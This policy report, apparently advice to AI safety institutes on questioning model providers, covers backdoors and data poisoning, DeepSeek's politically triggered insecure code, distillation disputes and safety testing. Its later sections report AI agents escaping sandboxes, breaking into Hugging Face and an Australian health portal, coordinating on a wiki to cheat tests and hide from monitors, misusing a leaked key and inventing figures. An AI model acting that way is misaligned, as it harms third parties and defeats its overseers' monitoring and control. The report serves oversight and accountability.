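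Testing can show what a model says about Taiwan, but not who decided it should say that, so the institute has to ask the provider. China's rules for public AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese provider with a public chatbot can't plausibly claim to have no political instructions. The more useful questions are which subjects the instructions cover, who wrote them, and whether they apply to the downloadable model as well as the app. The institute should ask American providers about political instructions too. A July 2025 executive order told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and a company might well adjust its models to keep those customers.

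### Backdoors

A backdoor is much harder to find than political slant because it stays hidden until its trigger appears, and the trigger can be a phrase, a date, a file name or almost anything else in the model's input.

Ordinary testing would find a hidden trigger only by luck. A trigger of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of 10¹⁶ phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 300 years. Testers who happened on the trigger might still overlook the bad behaviour if it were subtle, such as a small flaw in a long program.

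In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this backdoor. Adversarial training taught some of their backdoored models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

A few months later the company reported a partial remedy. Researchers could use a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. But the classifier gives a warning only after the trigger has appeared. The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, and one that a hostile developer had designed to escape detection might look different inside the model.

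Other methods try to find the trigger in advance. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that relies on a model's tendency to memorise the examples that planted its backdoor. It extracts fragments of those examples and tries them as triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights and had been tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that put a different flaw into each program would be harder to find.

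In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it that nobody could feasibly find just by querying it. Testers who have only a chatbot or programming interface therefore can't rule out a backdoor.

Access to the training data would help institutes a lot. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that the company had secretly trained to pursue an odd goal. The three teams that had the weights and the training data identified the goal, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. The goal wasn't a backdoor with a trigger, but the result is a good reason to ask to inspect the data.

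#### What CAISI has reported

CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, but its published findings barely mention them. NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation covers agent hijacking, jailbreaks and CCP narratives but gives no finding about backdoors. The reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also give none.

These reports don't describe a search for backdoors either. CAISI may have looked and found nothing, kept its findings classified, or not looked. A foreign government shouldn't take this omission as evidence that the models have no backdoors, or tell the public that the Americans have found backdoors in Chinese models. CAISI could resolve much of the doubt by adding a sentence to each report on whether it searched and how.

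#### Who could have planted one

People outside the provider could also plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models did not need more. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. But almost anyone can put 250 pages on the web, so an honest company could introduce a backdoor by accident when it trains on pages its crawler collected.

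Providers should say how they screen outside data, how many people can change the training data or the weights, and whether a second person has to approve each change. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions. Users noticed within hours, but a change to the weights that affected the model's behaviour only in response to a trigger could go unnoticed for years, and the provider's records might be the only trace of it.

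A provider's claim that it tested for backdoors means very little by itself. An institute should ask whether the provider tried its method on a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, and how often the method found it.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The closest thing to a publicly documented trigger in a widely used model appears in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. The company tested DeepSeek's full R1 model, running it from the downloaded weights to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's app.

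The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details to the prompts, such as that the code was for a financial institution or for a group run by Uyghurs. They used 121 versions of these details and sent each combination of task and details five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model rated the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 cases that a person also rated.

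R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms, but the difference is about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

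R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. In some cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then refused in its answer.

Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure could easily be five percentage points too high or too low. Among 121 versions, a few would also stand out by chance. The pattern across several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive is more convincing than any one percentage. The AI judge's mistakes probably don't explain this pattern, unless the judge was harsher on code for Tibetans.

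CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values had given names like "Falun Gong" negative associations, which then made its work on unrelated tasks worse. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to confirm this hypothesis. DeepSeek could help by describing what behavior it rewarded in the later stages of R1's training.

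The cause matters little to a Tibetan charity whose website has no working login. Institutes can learn from this to vary details that shouldn't affect the model's output, since a coding test that didn't mention politics would have missed the effect. Testers could run the same experiment on an American model with details about Iran or Palestinian groups, and ideally they would run both experiments.

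A department that hosts R1 itself can retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version it had trained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that R1 tended to avoid. Such retraining deals with the refusals, but the department would still have to test whether the code had improved.

### Copying from other companies' models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms, usually through false accounts.

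#### The accusations

DeepSeek was the first company accused. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American work, and DeepSeek did not comment publicly (Liu 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*).

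DeepSeek addressed the use of OpenAI's outputs in training in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. In material that Stanford CRFM collected, the company conceded that some web pages in its data contained many answers from OpenAI models, but said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of pretraining. It also told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Both denials may be true, but neither covers every stage of training or any later model. An institute should therefore ask whether the provider used outputs from another company's models at any stage of training.

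Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. As evidence it cited internet addresses, shared payment methods and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

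Anthropic said the DeepSeek accounts had sometimes asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those topics. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used an American model to help produce the evasions that CAISI later measures.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reported. By September, it was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). That month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of model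 distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Moonshot faces the most specific charge. In July, Kratsios said that its new model, Kimi K3, had distilled Fable, which Anthropic had released the month before (Nusca, *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing industrial distillation problem*, 2026). In September, OpenAI claimed that there had been more than 10,000 attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core of the activity to people connected with Moonshot but couldn't establish that all the operators belonged to one group (Infobae, *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques*, 2026). The attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot released K3, so most of them probably contributed nothing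 to K3's first release.

#### The replies, and how good the evidence is

The companies have said very little. Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios when Park wrote, and *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) noted that Alibaba did not answer a Chinese state newspaper's request for comment. The Chinese government replied for them in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2026), which called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones to be copies.

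The timing argument has some force for K3, since Moonshot had access to Fable for only about five weeks. But the later stages of training, where another model's answers help most, can take a few weeks or less. The charge of a double standard also has some basis. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* pointed out that many people accuse the same American companies of training on others' data without permission.

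The accusers' logs are decent evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers on a large scale. They are weaker evidence of what the Chinese companies did with those answers, because only the companies know what went into training. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and its findings support the export controls it has long argued for.

Independent evidence of distillation is thin. In August 2026 eight researchers reported that Kimi and GLM models behaved in ways consistent with distillation from American models' hidden reasoning, but one of them stressed that there was "no proof", according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*. A Chinese model introducing itself as Claude or ChatGPT is also weak evidence, because it could have learned that from the web.

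#### Why a safety assessor should care

An institute needs to know whether a model was distilled from another company's model because distillation can affect how it behaves. Whether the distillation broke the other company's terms of use is a matter for lawyers. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of the same danger. This is plausible because a model trained on a million of Claude's best coding answers would learn to code without learning to refuse harmful requests, unless the training data included refusals too. But the developer can train its own refusals afterwards, so testers should measure the safeguards directly instead of inferring them from the fact that the model was distilled.

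Unwanted behaviour can also pass from one model to another. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and it often showed stronger biases than R1. A ministry that chose this model because it was built on an American one would still have got the Chinese slant.

Distillation also affects forecasts. A company that learns from a stronger model may reach a dangerous level of skill with less computing power than an institute would expect. Its progress may also slow if it loses access to that model. Kratsios predicted such a slowdown in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic said in October that early results showed its new defences left distillers with 90 to 99% less data.

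Institutes should therefore ask every provider whose models generated text it trained on, including text in datasets it bought, at which stages it used that text, and roughly how much it used. Chinese companies may well refuse to answer while sanctions are a possibility. If they do, the institute can turn to the company that accused them. Anthropic could show British or Japanese testers a sample of the prompts it attributes to Moonshot. The testers could then concentrate on the skills those prompts were meant to elicit, beginning with whether Kimi refuses the harmful requests in those areas that Claude refuses.

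## Asking about dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security and incidents

A provider can test its model for months with the safeguards off before anyone else sees it, so it should know better than any outsider whether the model can break into a server or help someone make a nerve agent. It may also be the only one to know when something has gone wrong. An institute can ask about these things in roughly the order the provider learns them.

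| Stage | Questions | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Which dangerous capabilities did the provider test, on which version, and who did the testing? What result would have stopped the release, and who could have stopped it? | Results with sample outputs; the record of the release decision |
| At release | Which safeguards protect the model, and which of them still work on downloaded weights? | Refusal and jailbreak results with and without the provider's filters |
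| Throughout | Who can copy the weights? Which internal uses of the model does nobody monitor? | The latest outside security test; a list of internal uses and the monitoring on each |
| After something goes wrong | What counts as an incident? Who hears about it, and how soon? | The incident log; the dates of the last few notifications |

### Before release: tests, thresholds and the power to stop

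Providers that test for severe risks usually cover three areas. Cyber tests measure whether a model can find flaws in software and exploit them without human help. Biological and chemical tests measure how much a model would help someone with limited training to make a weapon. Tests for loss of human control check whether a model deceives its testers, hides what it can do or ignores the limits its operators set.

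A test result is hard to interpret without a threshold, meaning a result that the provider decided in advance would require stronger safeguards or a delay. If a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the company considers that dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic published figures for its model's hacking skills but had no formal threshold for them in its safety policy. An institute should also ask when the company chose its threshold, because a threshold does little to constrain a company that raises it just after a model reaches it.

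OpenAI's entry in the OECD's reporting scheme gives a weak answer about testing. The company wrote that it runs evaluations for "chemical, biological, cybersecurity, and model autonomy risks", using internal testing, red teaming (attacking the model as an adversary would) and outside help. This is probably true, but the passage names no model, test, result or threshold, so nobody could show it to be false.

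A sufficient answer would contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. With invented figures, it might read: "On 3 March we gave the release candidate, with its refusals removed, 40 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each. It solved 14. If it had solved 20, we would have given access only to customers whose identity we had checked. We paid two outside teams, who had access to the same version for three weeks, and one thought our limit of 20 was too high. Our head of security could have stopped the release and chose not to."

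OpenAI does publish much more in its system cards, the reports on testing and known risks that accompany its major models. An institute that receives the weak answer should ask for the relevant system card, and then about anything missing from it.

It matters which version of a model was tested, because companies often keep training a model after testing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), companies said whether they had released the same version that went through the final safety tests. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and xAI chose "yes" without further explanation. OpenAI also chose "yes", but added that it had tested an earlier saved version (a checkpoint) and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. OpenAI's answer is the most useful of the three because it leads to an obvious follow-up question, which is whether the company also repeated the tests that need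 human experts.

Providers should also name their outside testers and say who paid them, how long they had and whether they could publish without permission. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. So an institute shouldn't reject a provider's outside tests for falling short of the fourth level, or treat them as proof that the provider is honest.

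When an institute asks who can stop a release, the answer should include a job title and, if possible, an example. A company that has never delayed anything may have built only safe models, or it may have set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models after other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems in July. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

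### What providers publish unasked

Chinese developers rarely publish test results of this kind. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, The Indian Express reported. Only nine models had a result by launch.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains the method. The researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety, or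 credit a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions.

That last rule keeps the percentage low. A company that publishes a model in ten sizes and reports tests only on the largest scores one out of ten, even though the smallest may be too weak to help anyone carry out an attack. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name and divide up their versions differently. It also warned that the absence of a published result doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, also stresses that the review measured public disclosure, not internal testing.

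SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% can't show how far behind the Chinese ones are. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more useful to an institute because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts versions.

DeepSeek may have unpublished safety test results. According to Arab48, the company says in a general document about its models that it carries out safety evaluations and red teaming. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release without saying so publicly. This anonymous, second-hand claim is weak evidence, but an institute loses nothing by asking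 DeepSeek to share any results in confidence.

The engineering sections of Chinese technical papers can contain more safety information than the safety sections. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched the 2026 papers for signs of agents misbehaving. DeepSeek reported that a model had brought down internal systems, tried to forge official system instructions, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after the company blocked access. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. MiniMax admitted that its models cheated when writing mathematical proofs, but didn't say whether they also tried to escape their test environments.

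None of the papers described a model breaking out of a properly secured environment or into someone else's systems. Colville doesn't find this reassuring, because the company and the Chinese leadership would decide whether to disclose such an event in a paper.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the Chinese company Fangcun AI had published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. Fangcun found the model much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to leading closed models in several areas, although it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over obeying restrictions. An institute could ask DeepSeek whether it got similar results in its own tests.

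#### China's 2026 framework

Chinese officials have described several of the dangers that Chinese developers don't publish tests for. On 14 September 2026, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China published a new AI Safety Governance Framework (version 3.0, according to Wagner and Lindblad's *AI Safety in China*, 2026). The framework's list of risks includes models that acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safety controls, deceive evaluators and conceal their capabilities. It also includes the harm that agents with access to networks and files could do if they aren't properly isolated or monitored.

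China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. SemiAnalysis found that the framework does not base developers' duties on how capable their models are. A proposal in Compliance Week would add capability tests to the security assessments that public AI services in China already go through, which would require new technical standards but no new legal theory.

Foreign institutes can still draw questions from the framework. For example, they could ask DeepSeek how it checks whether a model is hiding its abilities. DeepSeek could hardly object, since a committee under its own regulator has named that danger.

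#### What American companies leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, so a British official writing to them starts with far more information than one writing to Z.ai. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The index only covers evidence up to 8 November 2025, so some of those gaps may have closed.

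A system card also describes a model the company is releasing. It needn't cover unreleased research models, and one of those caused the most serious incident of 2026 that OpenAI has described.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Providers often give one list of safeguards for a model that people can use in several ways. An institute should ask for a separate list for each way of using the model, starting with the bare weights.

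Models can differ greatly in how often they refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. Z.ai can filter requests to its own service, but those filters don't come with the downloaded model. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer reporters' questions about it.

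DeepSeek's own technical papers include a jailbreak rate up to three times those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. The company said that a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem, but Lingua Sinica's testers still got instructions for making drugs and weapons from DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running.

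Developers of open-weight models can't fix a safeguard in copies that people have already downloaded. They should say what they did before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or testing what the model could do once its refusals were trained away. They should also say whether they have a separate, lower threshold for publishing weights. A company might reasonably decide that a model is safe enough to offer through a monitored service but too good at hacking for its weights to be published.

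Closed models have weak safeguards too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on a wide range of harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair their models after release, so an institute should ask them how long they took to fix the last few jailbreaks reported to them.

Open weights also have a safety benefit, and institutes should in fairness let developers describe it. Hugging Face, a site where people download AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers change their methods faster than defenders such as hospitals can update their defences.

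### Protecting the weights and watching internal use

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run the model without the provider's filters or account bans, as they could with an open-weight model. The institute should ask how many people can copy the complete weights, whether one person could do it alone, and which attackers the defences are meant to stop.

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published a scale that makes answers to the last question easier to compare. It has five security levels, from keeping out amateurs (level 1) to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). A company that claims level 3 is claiming that it can usually keep out criminal syndicates and its own disloyal employees, which is much more specific than "We use industry-leading security".

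A full description of a company's defences would help a thief, so a foreign institute shouldn't ask for one by email. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read such material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Open-weight developers should answer the theft questions for models they haven't published yet, and explain how users can confirm that a downloaded file is genuine.

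#### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using sandboxes (computers isolated from the rest of the network). The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

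OpenAI first attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. In August, it reported that the main cause was an internal research model it had never intended to release. A questionnaire covering only released models and those awaiting release would have missed this model. Brundage and colleagues had argued in January, for much the same reason, that audits should cover a company's internal use of AI as well as its products.

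Before the breach, OpenAI could truthfully have told an institute that it used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning. The monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these hacking tests. OpenAI later worked out that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Institutes should therefore ask whether a company has such monitoring and which internal uses it doesn't cover.

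An institute should also ask how a worrying observation reaches someone who can stop the work. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and the hacking tests resumed. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An institute could ask other providers for the same level of detail, and ask OpenAI how often staff have paused an activity.

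The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI disclosed the connection quickly once it knew, but agents had been inside another company's systems for days before OpenAI noticed.

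OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI risks, to investigate. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI set the terms. The investigators had a few days on site and could examine roughly the week of the breach, but not a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access. When a provider offers an outside investigation as evidence, the institute should ask who decided what the investigators could see.

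### What counts as an incident

A provider that promises to report "serious incidents" will report only the incidents it considers serious. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a mostly inactive German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted directions to a backup. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

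According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had historically regarded misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" to write up in papers and system cards. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through its security process because it affected the security of two companies.

The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observed that a wiki full of agents fits neither category neatly. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report, though the Commission would not say when it arrived. Two members of the US Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like Hugging Face, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The Commission's power to fine OpenAI, which the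 two members lack, may help explain the difference.

An institute without legal powers can get a clearer answer by describing several cases and asking the provider to classify each one. For example:

- An agent leaves its sandbox but touches nothing outside the company.
- Agents fill a stranger's public website with messages to one another.
- An agent reads non-public files on a government server and changes nothing.
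- An employee copies the weights of an unreleased model to a personal computer.

The provider would say whether it would report each case, to whom and within how many days. It would then have to take a position on cases like the wiki one before one happened, when answering would be less embarrassing.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, provides some of this information. The company released six reports with it and promised to publish more without waiting for a full explanation or a fix. In one report, a model looking for a Californian county's budget figures found an access key that someone had left in a public code repository. It used the key without permission, failed to get the figures and made them up.

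TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette* describes three tracks for such cases: immediate disclosure, a minor investigation, and an extended investigation for those that involve third parties or serious risks. An internal safety group settles disagreements, and executives decide if it can't. Because the cases that matter most to outsiders get the longest investigation, an institute should ask whether OpenAI tells the people affected before it ends.

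### The Australian health portal

OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows why that timing matters. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal agent was researching public medical spending as part of a test. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*.

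OpenAI discovered the breach on about 11 August, while reviewing old records, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) put the total delay at 84 days. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and 30 afterwards. A legal duty to report within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by about a month. Only earlier monitoring could have reduced the rest, so an institute should ask both how long a provider took to discover an incident and how long it then took to report it.

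The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on nearly 100 pages of messages that a minister released at a senator's request. An institute that wants prompt warnings should give each foreign provider a phone number that somebody answers at night.

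#### What Australia asked and learned

A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Asked about the delay, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned it was better to warn people with partial information. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

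The inquiry learned that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Any institute could ask OpenAI how many of those organisations are in the institute's own country.

Kwon said OpenAI had found no other cases involving Australian websites. The reliability of that answer depends on how thoroughly the company has searched. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The search went back only to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. An institute should ask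 Anthropic which period and which records its search covered. A smaller company might honestly report no incidents because it can't afford a thorough search.

Kwon also promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. That is better than what happened in August, but it would still be a weak written answer about notification, because "immediately" could mean as soon as a monitor raises an alert or as soon as lawyers approve a summary a month later.

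A sufficient answer, again with invented details, might be: "Within 24 hours of a person or a monitor first flagging possible access to an outside system, even if we haven't confirmed it, we phone the system's owner and the national cybersecurity agency, and we email your duty officer. We say what we know, what we don't, and which records we are keeping. We did this four times last year, and the slowest took 31 hours." The institute could check the last sentence with the organisations that received the calls.

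#### Australia's planned rules

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This would probably cover the German wiki. The government did not publish the review's findings, so other countries can't examine the evidence for the recommendations before copying them.

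Ministers also plan a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties under consideration for AI companies, including allowing independent assessments, publishing safety frameworks and telling the government about incidents promptly. Companies that report in time would probably get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That seems sensible, since Australia learned of the breach only from OpenAI's own email. The reporting deadline was still unclear.

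OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. An institute in another country could therefore ask them to report to it on the same terms without waiting for a law.

### Incident reports and software flaws in China

Colville writes that measures issued in 2025 require Chinese companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Beijing would therefore be unlikely to tell a foreign institute about a Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face attack. If the victim were also Chinese, the institute might not hear from the victim either.

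Z.ai briefly offered another source of information, a public list on its website of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had identified. It said the list included only vulnerabilities that were already public. It later took the list down and announced that future findings would appear through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that Chinese companies can disclose only as much as the government lets them. Z.ai may have acted without an order, but rules in force since 2021 would have given it reason to be careful, because they forbid passing undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product.

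An institute in London or Canberra therefore shouldn't ask Z.ai for a list of unfixed software flaws, since handing it over could be a crime in China. It can ask whether Z.ai reports flaws to the software's maker, how quickly, and whether it tells a government agency first. A company with a list of thousands of undisclosed flaws, or an agency that receives it, has material for thousands of possible attacks.

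The same questions apply to American providers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists circumstances in which the company may make a flaw public, including when the software's maker agrees, when attackers are already using the flaw and when the law requires disclosure. The company keeps some discretion over timing. A Korean bank that runs the affected software would want to know whether OpenAI had also told anyone in the US government and, if so, how long before the bank could install a fix.

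## Checking the answers by testing the model

When a provider publishes its weights, an institute can independently check much of what the provider says about capability and safeguards. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, with enough detail for another institute to copy most of the method (CAISI, 2026).

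### Running the model without Z.ai

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's API or any other company's hosted version, so Z.ai could not read the test prompts or change the model during the tests. The results therefore apply only to the weights, and CAISI warned that tests of the hosted versions might come out differently, especially on safeguards and security.

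Anyone copying this should first confirm that the file is the one the developer published, since somebody may have altered and re-uploaded it. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking the developer's cryptographic signature before testing any behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). If there is no signature, they advise recording the file's integrity as an open risk.

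Test results also depend on the settings. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics tests, used a prompt that Z.ai had published. Mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt, so a tester who left it out would have underestimated the model.

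CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). A much lower score from CAISI's copy of the model would most likely have meant a mistake in the set-up. Matching scores rule out most such mistakes, but the model could still be less capable than its scores suggest if its training data included the questions.

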